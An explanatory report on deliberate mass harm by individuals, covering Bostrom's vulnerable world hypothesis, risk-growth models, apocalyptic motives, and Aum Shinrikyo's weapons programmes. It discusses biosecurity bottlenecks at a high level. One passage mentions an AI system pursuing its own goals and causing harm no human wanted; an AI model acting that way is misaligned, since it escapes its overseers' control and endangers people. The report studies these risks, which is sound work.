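# Deliberate mass harm by individuals with advanced technology, and whether faster development raises or lowers the risk

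## What is the danger, and why does the speed of technology matter to it?

Deliberate mass harm is intentional killing or destruction on a scale from thousands of deaths to the collapse of civilization. States have done most of it so far, because it required armies, factories and the obedience of many people. The danger considered here is that one person or a small group could do as much. The risk depends on how many people want to, how many of them can get the means, and how well everyone else can stop them or limit the damage. New technology can give more people the means, but it can also improve defences, so people who take the danger seriously disagree about whether it is a reason to speed up science or slow it down.

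The worry grew out of nuclear weapons. The editors of LessWrong, a discussion forum, find an early form of it in a 1945 speech to the House of Lords, in which Bertrand Russell asked whether a scientific society can survive or must destroy itself. Russell was thinking of war between states. The version about individuals owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) what would have happened if the laws of physics had allowed atomic bombs to be made cheaply.

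### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later learned that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both very hard and expensive to produce. That is a large part of why only nine states have nuclear weapons and why, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one.

Bostrom imagines a fictional history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard sees the danger and wants to keep the discovery secret, but he can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. Even if he reaches President Roosevelt, and Roosevelt manages to ban nuclear physics, the ban makes people curious. Some dismissed physicists guess the reason for it, and scientists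 abroad make the same discovery independently. Banning the materials also fails, because glass, metal and batteries are everywhere. Nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen begin destroying cities. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, governments survive by using informants, raiding constantly and executing on the spot anyone who has the materials, and people live without electricity or glass. In the pessimistic version, order breaks down completely.

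*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), by the physicist Michael Nielsen, gives a reason to doubt that great destruction must be expensive. The energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity at wholesale prices. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in today's money because the material was hard to make, a difficulty specific to the elements involved. Nielsen also argues that a simple recipe for catastrophe could exist without having already been found by accident, because chance explores very few of the possible arrangements of matter. A person who understands the physics can go straight to the dangerous ones.

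I think the thought experiment establishes fairly securely that if physics had allowed an easily made bomb, no institution of the 1930s or of today would have contained the consequences. None of this makes such a bomb likely.

### The hypothesis and its terms

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More precisely, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

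That condition is roughly the present state of the world, and it has three parts:

- Preventive policing is weak. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Global governance is weak. No reliable mechanism exists for solving worldwide coordination problems, above all where states see vital security interests at stake.
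- Motives are diverse. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom names these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom also defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. Today 15 per cent would be about 1.2 billion people. As a share of humanity, that is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. The Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom deliberately sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know which dangers would justify drastic precautions, and a billion deaths would be enough. An attack that killed ten thousand people would be mass harm in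 the sense used here but would fall far below this threshold, so an argument about devastation does not automatically apply to smaller attacks, or the other way round.

Bostrom calls the danger from individuals a Type-1 vulnerability, which exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the less easy it has to be to meet this definition, as two further scenarios show. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. Bostrom thinks this might fall short of a Type-1 vulnerability, because most cities would probably survive even though terrorist organizations would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", a team of the same size and skill spends a year making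 a biological agent that can kill billions after release at a single point. One success anywhere would be enough to cause devastation, and Bostrom expects that civilization would probably fall within a few years.

In the original easy nukes scenario, many people acting separately reach the threshold. One person with one bomb destroys one city and would find it very hard to destroy hundreds alone, but hundreds of people who have never met could each destroy one. Bostrom says that this "almost follows" from the law of large numbers, given that any randomly chosen person has some small but appreciable chance of wanting to do such a thing, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion, greed or curiosity. The conclusion depends on how large that chance is. At one in a million, a world of eight billion contains thousands of such people, but at one in ten billion it may well contain none. The chance has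 to be estimated from evidence about actual people, because the thought experiment doesn't establish it.

Most writers on the subject expect a real case to come from biology, partly because pathogens, unlike bombs, copy themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what a sudden speed-up of technology could bring, notes that the Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europeans and forecasts that engineered pathogens could be worse. It projects that without very substantial defensive preparation, a single release could kill most people on Earth, and that rapid progress would lower the expertise and resources an attacker needs. This is a projection about organisms that nobody is known to have made. But the scenario is closer to bio-doom than to easy nukes, so the danger remains even if the residual, the people willing to carry out such an attack, is tiny.

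Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen describes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which it is extremely unlikely that anyone will attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. He sees a continuum between the two positions, which seems right. He also points out that how vulnerable the world is depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a microbe can start a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity, so the same discovery could be ruinous in one decade and manageable in another. Bostrom similarly describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. A vulnerability opens when someone finds an easy way to cause mass harm, and closes when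 affordable protection arrives or civilization loses the ability to use the method. It may never close if protection is impossible.

### Malice, and what is not malice

Bostrom has separate categories for cases in which technology could devastate civilization without anyone wanting that. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something terrible. His example is a nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first survives, so each side attacks out of fear of the other. In a Type-2b vulnerability, millions of ordinary people each do slight damage for slight gain, as in a much worse version of global warming. In a Type-0 vulnerability, well-meaning, well-coordinated people adopt a technology whose hidden risk turns out to be fatal.

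These dangers are worth separating because they respond to different remedies. A state that fears a first strike will behave better if someone removes the fear, and a polluter will behave better if someone taxes the pollution. No similar incentive works on a person who wants to kill millions and does not mind dying. Such malice is rare, so the danger it poses on this scale depends on how many people have access to the technology. If only one in a million actors with access to nuclear missiles would choose to launch them, the world is fairly safe when a handful have access, but not when hundreds of millions do.

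Reckless people are harder to classify. Someone who publishes a dangerous method to advance a career or gain an audience does not intend mass harm and is not part of the apocalyptic residual, but may give the method to people who are. This report therefore covers recklessness as one way those people get access to dangerous methods.

An AI system that pursued its own goals would be a different danger, because it could cause harm that no human wanted. Bostrom treats a race to build machine superintelligence as a possible Type-2a vulnerability, since a developer might launch a system before it is safe for fear of losing the lead. When the danger comes from individuals, AI is a tool that both attackers and defenders could use.

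### Risk over time

Arguments about speed need a way to add up danger from year to year. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If a country has a 1 per cent chance this year of a disastrous attack, its hazard rate is 1 per cent a year. Cumulative risk is the hazard rate added up over the whole period, and it is not itself a probability (it can exceed 1). The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), use the standard formula that connects the two:

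probability of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

At 1 per cent a year for fifty years, cumulative risk is 0.5 and the chance of survival is about 61 per cent. If the rate stays at 1 per cent for ever, cumulative risk grows without limit and the chance of survival falls towards zero. If the rate instead halves every decade, cumulative risk never exceeds 0.2, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 82 per cent. So a steady small risk can be worse than a larger one that fades, and a long future is possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mean extinction or an equally permanent loss, but the same arithmetic applies to any disaster.

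State risk lasts as long as the world stays in a given condition. *State vs. step risk*, on the EA Forum, uses the example of an asteroid. If nobody can deflect one, the chance of an impact by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029 because another year has passed. Transition risk, which Bostrom calls step risk, comes from making a change, and its size does not in general depend on how long the change takes. For example, Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this. If there had been a real chance of ignition, the world would have faced it once, whether the test came in 1945 or 1955. The later date would have helped only if physicists had used the extra ten years to find out whether the atmosphere would ignite.

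Deliberate misuse does not fit well with the EA Forum entry's association of state risks with nature and step risks with human activity. It is man-made, but once people have the means and no defence exists, each further year brings another chance that someone will act, as with an asteroid strike. Some cases involve both kinds of risk. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on when to switch on a superintelligent AI system, gives the example of a biological capability that briefly raises the risk from disease, then permanently lowers it. Delaying such a capability puts off the new risk but prolongs exposure to the existing one.

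### Where speed comes in

Speed could matter in three ways, and an invented example shows how they can work against each other. Suppose that small groups will be able to make a pandemic weapon ten years from now, and that a defence which makes it harmless will arrive in fifteen. In the five years between, the chance of an attack is 2 per cent a year.

One effect of faster development is to shorten the time people are exposed. At the original pace, the gap between weapon and defence lasts five years and cumulative risk is 0.10. If all technology moves twice as fast, the weapon comes in year five and the defence halfway through year eight, so the gap shrinks to two and a half years and cumulative risk falls to 0.05. Bostrom remarks that even a single month could be important if a dangerous technology imposes a significant risk every month until defences are in place.

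Faster development also leaves less time to prepare, because it does not by itself speed up laws, stockpiles or treaties. Suppose the example also includes a law on the sale of dangerous materials that takes eight years to agree and enforce, and that cuts the hazard rate to 0.5 per cent. At the original pace, the law is in force two years before the weapon exists, and cumulative risk over the five-year gap is 0.025. At double the pace, the law comes too late to help, and cumulative risk is 0.05. Doubling the pace halved the risk in the example without the law, but doubles it here. Bostrom thinks there could be very little time between a danger becoming plain to everyone and protection having to be ready. Protection might even be needed before the danger is plain, for instance if officials cannot explain the threat without spreading the means to carry it out.

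The risk also depends on the order in which weapons and protections arrive. Both calculations assumed that everything speeds up equally, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their basic result holds only if it does. Real decisions often concern a single field or tool. If only the weapon is developed twice as fast, the gap in the example grows from five years to ten. If only the defence is, it is ready two and a half years before the weapon and the gap never opens. This is the aim of what Bostrom calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones.

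## How does the risk grow as more people gain the means?

The pandemic weapon example assumed a 2 per cent yearly chance of attack. A hazard rate like that depends on three quantities: N, the number of people able to carry out an attack; q, the fraction of them who try in a given year; and s, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

For any one able person, the chance of both trying and succeeding this year is q × s, and the chance of no successful attack by that person is 1 − qs. If the N people act independently, the chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − qs) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − qs)^N. When qs is tiny this is almost exactly e^(−Nqs), so

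yearly probability of at least one success = 1 − e^(−Nqs)

The product Nqs is the hazard rate, the expected number of successful attacks per year. When Nqs is well below one, it nearly equals the probability of at least one successful attack in a year, so halving N, q or s roughly halves that probability. At Nqs = 1 the probability is 63 per cent. As Nqs increases further, the probability levels off towards 100 per cent, but the expected number of attacks keeps growing.

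In an invented example, 30,000 people have the means, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. Nqs is then 0.003, and the risk is about 0.3 per cent a year, or 26 per cent a century. If 30 million people have the means and q and s stay the same, Nqs is 3 and the risk is about 95 per cent a year.

If N starts at 30,000 and doubles every year, the cumulative expected number of successes passes one in the ninth year.

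| Year | People able to act | Expected successes so far | Chance of at least one so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 480,000 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 8 | 3.8 million | 0.77 | 53% |
| 9 | 7.7 million | 1.5 | 78% |
| 10 | 15.4 million | 3.1 | 95% |

If q is ten times smaller, the total passes one in the twelfth year, only three years later. As long as the initial risk is small, the chance of at least one success rises from 5 to 95 per cent in about six doublings whatever the starting values, because cumulative risk has to rise about 58-fold.

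In practice, the number of people with the means, N, may jump instead of doubling smoothly. In an interview with Asterisk, *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt says that at least 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus from scratch, but that nobody knows of a virus that would cause a new pandemic if someone released it. Esvelt (2021) told the US House of Representatives that, as far as anyone knew, no actors had credible pandemic-class weapons, but that thousands were likely to get them in the near future. An attacker has to know which virus to use and obtain an infectious sample. Since many people could already make the sample, the publication of one suitable virus could take N from zero to thousands at once. *Delay, Detect, Defend*, which Esvelt wrote for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, projects that tens of thousands of people will have the means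 within a decade.

### Three published versions

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines an Earth of 10 billion people, 500 of whom have access to a "doomsday button" that would cause total destruction. If each of the 500 has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by accident, the chance that somebody does is 99 per cent per decade. The arithmetic is right, and the size of the rest of the population doesn't affect it. But Torres offers the 1 per cent only as an illustration, and it measures error, which anyone can commit. If the same 500 people never made mistakes, and each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of choosing to press the button, the risk would be about 0.5 per cent per decade. Torres's figures are therefore not evidence about malice, although people sometimes discuss error and malice together.

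The physician John Sotos built a model of deliberate or reckless destruction through biotechnology. In Sotos (2017), *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, which appeared in its journal version in 2019, E people are able to end civilization and each has a probability P of doing so in any year. P therefore does the work of q and s together. The chance of surviving y years is

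(1 − P)^(Ey)

and the median lifetime, the point by which half of such civilizations would have ended, is about 0.7/(EP) years. With the invented inputs above it is about 230 years for 30,000 people and under three months for 30 million. Sotos used data from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, as a guide to E, and arrived at median lifetimes of decades to centuries. He proposes this as a reason why nobody has detected other civilizations. His E rests on some data, but no comparable data exist for P, the chance that a capable person would end civilization. Since the lifetime is inversely proportional to P, an error of a factor of a hundred in P turns decades into millennia.

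Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, object that Sotos keeps the number of able people constant, although he does also work out a version in which it grows. In their own model the number grows exponentially, because equipment gets cheaper. They add that a falling price can bring in buyers faster than it falls: if wealth follows the power law they cite for the United States, halving a price triples the number of people who can afford the thing. (Being able to afford a laboratory is of course not the same as being able to use one.)

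They conclude that risk grows at least "double exponentially". The expected number of successes grows exponentially, like N, and the chance of survival is e to the power of minus that number, so the chance of survival falls double exponentially. The risk itself grows only exponentially while it is small. In their worked case, each agent has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the cumulative probability rises from 1.4 per cent to 98.7 per cent in ten years. They call such a period a "dangerous decade" and thought in 2018 that one could begin in the 2020s.

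The paper is a draft, with some of its authors' queries still in the text, and its calculation has two faults. It multiplies the number of agents in the latest year by all the years elapsed, as if all of them had been there from the beginning. Adding up the years properly gives a risk of about 36 per cent instead of the paper's 98.7, and the risk reaches 96 per cent four years later. The growth rate used also corresponds to a doubling every 1.4 years, not every two years as the paper states. With both faults corrected, the risk takes about twelve years to rise from 5 to 95 per cent. "Dangerous decade" still roughly describes the curve, but the model cannot show when that decade starts.

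A further version also lets the danger from each agent, s, grow. Catastrophe then goes from unlikely to almost certain within a single doubling of N, the number of agents. That result comes from assuming that s grows as a double exponential, with no cap to keep the probability from exceeding one. A milder assumption is that s doubles whenever N does. The hazard rate then quadruples with each doubling of N, so the change from unlikely to almost certain takes three doublings instead of six. This pattern holds only until s is too high to double again.

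### Independence and the willingness to attack

All these calculations assume that each person decides alone. Some attackers would work in teams, in which case N should count teams. Attackers also copy one another. Bostrom expects more people to think of using a weapon after someone has used it, so the first successful attack would raise q for everyone else.

The effect of imitation depends on how many successful attacks it takes to cause devastation. If the expected number of attacks stays at 0.003 a year but they come in bursts of five, a burst happens only 0.0006 times a year, and the chance of at least one attack is lower than the formula gives. Such clustering would lower the risk from a pathogen that needs a single release, but raise it for easy nukes, where devastation takes hundreds of bombs. If a first attack inspires others that would not otherwise have happened, the expected number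 of attacks also rises.

The formula also needs a single value of q, and nobody knows it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that q is one in 100,000 and a 90 per cent chance that it is zero. The average is still one in a million, but the risk over a century with 30,000 people who have the means is about 9.5 per cent, rather than 26. Using the average in the formula overstates the chance of at least one success, because much of the average comes from cases with many attacks. Sotos claims instead that a spread in P lowers survival, which is true if the actors differ from one another in known ways, though the effect is very slight when every P is small, but false if the spread reflects ignorance about all of them.

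Something similar happens if willingness is a lasting trait, because the formula in effect gives the same 30,000 people a new chance of being willing every year. If one person in a million is permanently willing and no one else ever becomes so, the chance that the group contains at least one such person is only about 3 per cent. The risk over a century then depends mostly on how many new people acquire the skill, and much less on how many years those who already have it keep it.

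The people with the skill may also differ from everyone else. Torres illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In one, nearly everybody has access to weapons that could destroy the world, but they are all peaceable. In the other, there is only one such weapon, but the quarter of the population with access to it are psychopaths. The second world is more dangerous, even though it has fewer weapons and fewer people with access. Willingness can also vary with the weapon. Torres suggests that someone who wants to end all suffering would look for a weapon likely to kill everyone, while an eco-anarchist who wants civilization to collapse would not. A value of q for one technology therefore may not apply to another.

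Years of training probably filter out some dangerous people, and if so, making the training unnecessary would raise q along with N. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, worries about this in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes. He accepts that many terrorists are relatively well educated, but writes that most individual bad actors are disturbed people, and that the unskilled among them might gain the most from AI that made killing easier. On this view, q is lower among today's experts than among the people AI could newly equip, so risk would grow faster than N. Estimating q for either group requires historical evidence.

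### Success, skill and defence

The jump from 0.3 to 95 per cent a year assumed that the thirty-millionth person is as likely to succeed as the first, but newcomers would usually be less skilled. If 30 million novices each had a one in 100,000 chance of success per attempt, they would add only 0.0003 to the hazard rate, a tenth of what the 30,000 experts contribute. A large increase in N can therefore add less risk than a small rise in s among the experts.

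Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the many poorly resourced actors add very little to the risk from the worst biological weapons. He is responding to a 2020 analysis by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson, who held that such people together make up most of the danger even though each is a small threat. Sandberg and Nelson conceded that their conclusion might fail if one step towards a weapon were much harder than the others. Montague thinks that step is testing whether a new organism will spread. Spread depends mostly on the hosts and surroundings the organism meets, so its maker cannot predict it from the design, and cages and animal models are poor substitutes for human society. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as hard as the earlier ones, and says that neither biotechnology nor AI removes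 the difficulty, because the missing data must come from the real world.

If Montague is right, s is practically zero for almost everyone in N. But his multipliers are judgements, and he starts from the premise that empirical data are lacking. His argument also applies only to organisms that are new to the defenders. He allows that smallpox, which someone could make from synthetic DNA, is an exception, but answers that doctors would recognize it and already have vaccines. He and Esvelt disagree most sharply over who would do the difficult research. Esvelt fears that well-meaning scientists will identify a pandemic virus and publish it, sparing the attacker that work. Montague's doubts about laboratory tests apply to those scientists too, so their prediction might be wrong. But an attacker who can choose from several published candidates needs only one of the predictions to be right.

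Defence also changes s. If protection halved s every time N doubled, the hazard rate would stay at 0.003 a year. The table above shows the hazard if N doubles every year for a decade and no defence improves.

### Is destruction getting easier at all?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts the trend that the growth models depend on. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he notes that many people in technology believe small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes, but says he has yet to see a data series showing this for any of them. He cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also cites Sandberg, who co-wrote the analysis that Montague attacks. Sandberg reported in 2018 that the theoretical lethality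 of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and that the heavier weapons need large support teams. He found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

This objection is serious for anyone who treats the growth of N as established. It counts for less against the possibility of growth, because the record of past damage would look much the same with or without growth until late in the process. In the yearly doubling example, N has grown sixteenfold by the end of year five, but there is still a 91 per cent chance that nothing has happened. This also makes the growth models very hard to refute in time. Better evidence would come from directly measuring how many people can complete each step, at what cost, and how often they fail.

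Shovelain and Turchin argue that the curve might not run to its end, because a smaller catastrophe, one that stops technological progress without causing extinction, may well come first and prevent the larger one. They expect this if progress is slow. But if the number of dangerous agents grows very quickly, several smaller catastrophes could happen at once and add up to a global one.

The formula gives a rough estimate of the difference. If N doubles at a steady rate, then once the chance of a first success reaches 50%, the expected number of successes takes about 1.3 doubling times to rise by one. That is about sixteen months if N doubles every year, and about thirteen years if it doubles every ten. A slower spread of the means would therefore give people more time after the first disaster to find out what happened and restrict access or build defences, provided they can survive that disaster.

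## How many people want to cause mass harm, and what happened when they tried?

The willingness to attack has the least evidence of any quantity in the risk formula. Most of that evidence comes from a few people who said they wanted destruction on a very large scale, and from the death tolls of ordinary terrorism.

### Who would press the button

In *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) imagines a world in which every person has a button that would kill everyone. Anyone who pressed it on purpose would have to accept their own death and want everyone else's. That rules out states and most political movements, which want to outlive their enemies. Even a suicide bomber usually dies so that a group can survive. More people would want to press a button that only wrecked civilization, because they could hope to survive.

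Besides states and superintelligent machines, Torres describes three kinds of people who might press one button or the other. One kind, probably the most numerous in Torres's view, has a private grievance or delusion. Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold killed thirteen people at Columbine High School in 1999, and if their propane bombs had gone off, all 488 students in the cafeteria might have died. Harris had written in his journal about killing mankind. In 2004 Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had lost a long zoning dispute, drove an armoured bulldozer through buildings in his town, apparently taking care to hurt nobody, before shooting himself. Torres treats him as a model of someone who might destroy civilization without wanting to kill.

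Others act for the sake of nature. James Lee, who wanted people to stop having children, took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices in 2010, and police shot him dead. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial society but not the human species. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) gives a clearer example of people who wanted almost everyone dead. A group called RISE planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened people. Chicago police arrested its two student founders in 1972 after recruits informed on them.

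The third kind believes the world must end so that a better one can begin. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the best-known example. Its members expected to survive the catastrophe. The members of Heaven's Gate, an American cult, expected to leave the Earth by dying, and 39 of them killed themselves in 1997 without harming anyone else. Torres found no notable group that wanted both its own death and everyone else's.

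In a shorter article, Torres adds negative utilitarians, who hold that the only moral aim is to reduce suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that this view seems to recommend destroying humanity. In 2023 Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had adopted it. In May 2025 a man with a closely related belief, that it is wrong to bring people into existence, bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others.

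Torres's judgements about who would press the button are guesses. A teenager who murders his schoolmates may hate the whole world, or he may want other people to survive and notice him. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later also sorted dangerous people by aim: killing a large share of humanity, destroying civilization, starting a global war, or causing extinction. Aim and motive can vary separately. RISE and Kaczynski both acted in the name of nature, but only RISE's aim required nearly everyone to die.

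### No one has counted them

There is no sound estimate of how many people want to cause mass harm. The closest thing to one is Kallenborn and Ackerman's remark that, out of 8 billion people, "at least a handful" will almost certainly decide to exterminate humanity. Like Bostrom, they infer this from the size and variety of the world's population.

If the true number were five, one person in 1.6 billion would be willing. If willingness were also unrelated to skill, the chance that a group of 30,000 skilled people included at least one of the five would be about one in 50,000. At one willing person in a million, the invented figure used earlier, the chance would be about 3 per cent. Nothing in this literature shows which figure is closer to the truth.

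The number of people with apocalyptic beliefs is also a poor guide to how many want to cause mass harm. Torres cites a 2010 Pew poll in which 41 per cent of Americans said that Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050, but hardly any of those tens of millions of people are trying to bring about the end. Torres also expects environmental breakdown to produce more apocalyptic movements. Kallenborn and Ackerman see a danger only in believers who think they must cause the destruction themselves, and regard those preparing for someone else to cause it as generally harmless.

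They also argue that the need for accomplices protects the world. An individual would find it much harder than a group to do harm on this scale, and nearly everyone in the group would have to share the aim. People join ordinary terrorist groups out of family loyalty, romance or a taste for excitement, but few would accept the end of the world for those reasons. The remaining motive is shared ideology, and few ideologies have extinction as a goal. This seems right about recruitment, but a group can also change people after they join.

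### What happened when they tried

Aum's members did not join to kill anyone. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the cult's weapons programmes with the help of former insiders. Bleek, who took part in the early stages of their research, describes it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult began as a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara ran in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. He first taught that his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. His inner circle covered up an accidental death in 1988, murdered a member who wanted to leave, and later murdered a lawyer, his wife and their baby son. Each crime made the next one easier to commit and made it harder for anyone to leave.

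Aum seems to have turned to mass killing after the 1990 parliamentary election, on which it spent millions of dollars and won very few votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, millions of dollars to spend on weapons, and medical and scientific graduates among its leaders. It repeatedly tried to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, but no one is known to have fallen ill. However, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, and another on the Tokyo subway the next year killed thirteen and injured thousands.

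Bleek blames Aum's biological failures on poor management about as much as on the difficulty of the work. The head of the programme had studied virology but had little practical experience with bacteria. Aum began large-scale production before anyone had shown that the product was harmful. Its leaders were easily distracted, and pursued earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. When police arrested three of them over a land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid to follow and dismantled its own weapons facilities. Bleek thinks that if Aum had overcome any one obstacle, several others would still have stopped it.

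In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig similarly contrasts chemistry, in which a trained person can work from instructions, with bacteriology, which takes practical skill gained only in the laboratory. Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) stresses that the cult failed despite money, dedicated staff and strong motivation. But the cult also had time to improve, because nobody tested the samples police collected in 1993, when neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, until after the subway attack. Aum kept trying after every failure, although Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

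Al-Qaeda's leaders believed such warnings. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the organization's head, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda recruited a few people with scientific training and set up a small programme in Afghanistan, but it had no usable weapon when the American-led invasion of late 2001 broke up the programme. Its efforts to obtain nuclear material also failed. It used hijacked aircraft to kill nearly 3,000 people on September 11, 2001.

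The Rajneeshees, a religious commune in Oregon, were more competent but sought much less harm. In 1984, some of the commune's leaders infected restaurant customers in The Dalles with salmonella to test a plan for keeping voters at home during a county election. At least 751 people fell ill and nobody died. The leaders then dropped the plan. Investigators established that the outbreak was deliberate only the following year, after the commune had split and its guru had publicly accused his former aides.

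The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and infected seventeen others. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory, had sent them alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, and a National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence was not enough by itself to establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI is right, the attacker had skills that Aum lacked and needed no accomplices. The letters warned their readers about the anthrax or told them to take an antibiotic, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

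According to Bleek, Aum's programme and these letters are the only two known attempts outside governments to make and spread airborne biological weapons. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that in the years after the subway attack, several prominent politicians and scholars predicted that an unconventional terrorist attack would cause mass casualties within five or ten years. About twenty-five years after Aum's attack, this had not happened.

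### Three ways to threaten everyone

Nobody has come close to destroying civilization through terrorism, so we can judge whether it is possible only from failed attempts and from reasoning about what success would take. Kallenborn and Ackerman use both, and distinguish three ways terrorists might do it.

In an existential attack, the attackers try to cause extinction or global collapse, either directly or by provoking others. Kallenborn and Ackerman think engineered pathogens are the only existing weapon terrorists could plausibly use to do this directly, because pathogens spread by themselves. Natural limits on disease and the human response to it would still make this difficult, and experts disagree about how much easier biotechnology will make it. Terrorists could not collect enough nuclear weapons themselves, so they would have to trick states into a nuclear war, and their success would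 depend on how the frightened leaders reacted.

An existential spoiler sabotages protection against some other danger. For example, if an asteroid were heading for Earth, an insider who wrecked the only mission to deflect it could destroy humanity without directly harming anyone. The sabotage might require only modest skill, but it would work only if the danger was close and there was no time for another attempt to stop it. By contrast, if someone bombed a climate summit, governments could hold another one a few weeks later.

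An attacker could cause systemic harm without wanting to end the world. A smaller biological attack might lead governments to restrict research so severely that scientists could not respond to a later pandemic. Governments might also neglect other dangers while fighting terrorism, as could happen after another attack like September 11, or they might respond recklessly. An attacker with few resources could set off such a chain of events, but a great deal would have to go wrong afterwards.

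Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists' ambitions have far exceeded their capabilities so far, and that terrorism is extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term. They give no figure for the likelihood, and they admit that past failures may be a poor guide to successful attacks. They also say that artificial intelligence and rapid prototyping might lower the barriers considerably. Their conclusion is about extinction and the collapse of civilization, and an attack could kill a million people without coming close to causing either.

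### How the death tolls are distributed

The record of ordinary terrorism is much larger. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007 to examine whether an attack the size of September 11 was an outlier. About 8 per cent of recent attacks killed ten or more people. September 11, for which they counted only the 2,749 deaths in New York, was nearly six times as deadly as the next largest attack, the August 2007 truck bombings at Sinjar in Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

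Death tolls of this kind have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values turn up far more often than they would on a bell curve. For attacks that killed at least ten people, the data fit a power law:

share of attacks that kill at least x people ∝ x^(−1.4)

An attack ten times as deadly is therefore about 25 times as rare. The few largest attacks might distort such a curve, so Clauset and Woodard removed September 11 from the data and drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks. They fitted a curve to each sample, used it to estimate the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths, and averaged the results.

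Under the power law, any one deadly attack had about a one in 37,000 chance of being at least as deadly as September 11. Over 13,274 attacks, that gives a 30 per cent chance of at least one. Two other curves that fit about equally well gave 11 and 19 per cent. When the start of the tail was estimated rather than fixed, the power-law figure rose to 35 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 18 to 67. The estimates are rough, but all of them imply that an attack as deadly as September 11 was not a statistical outlier.

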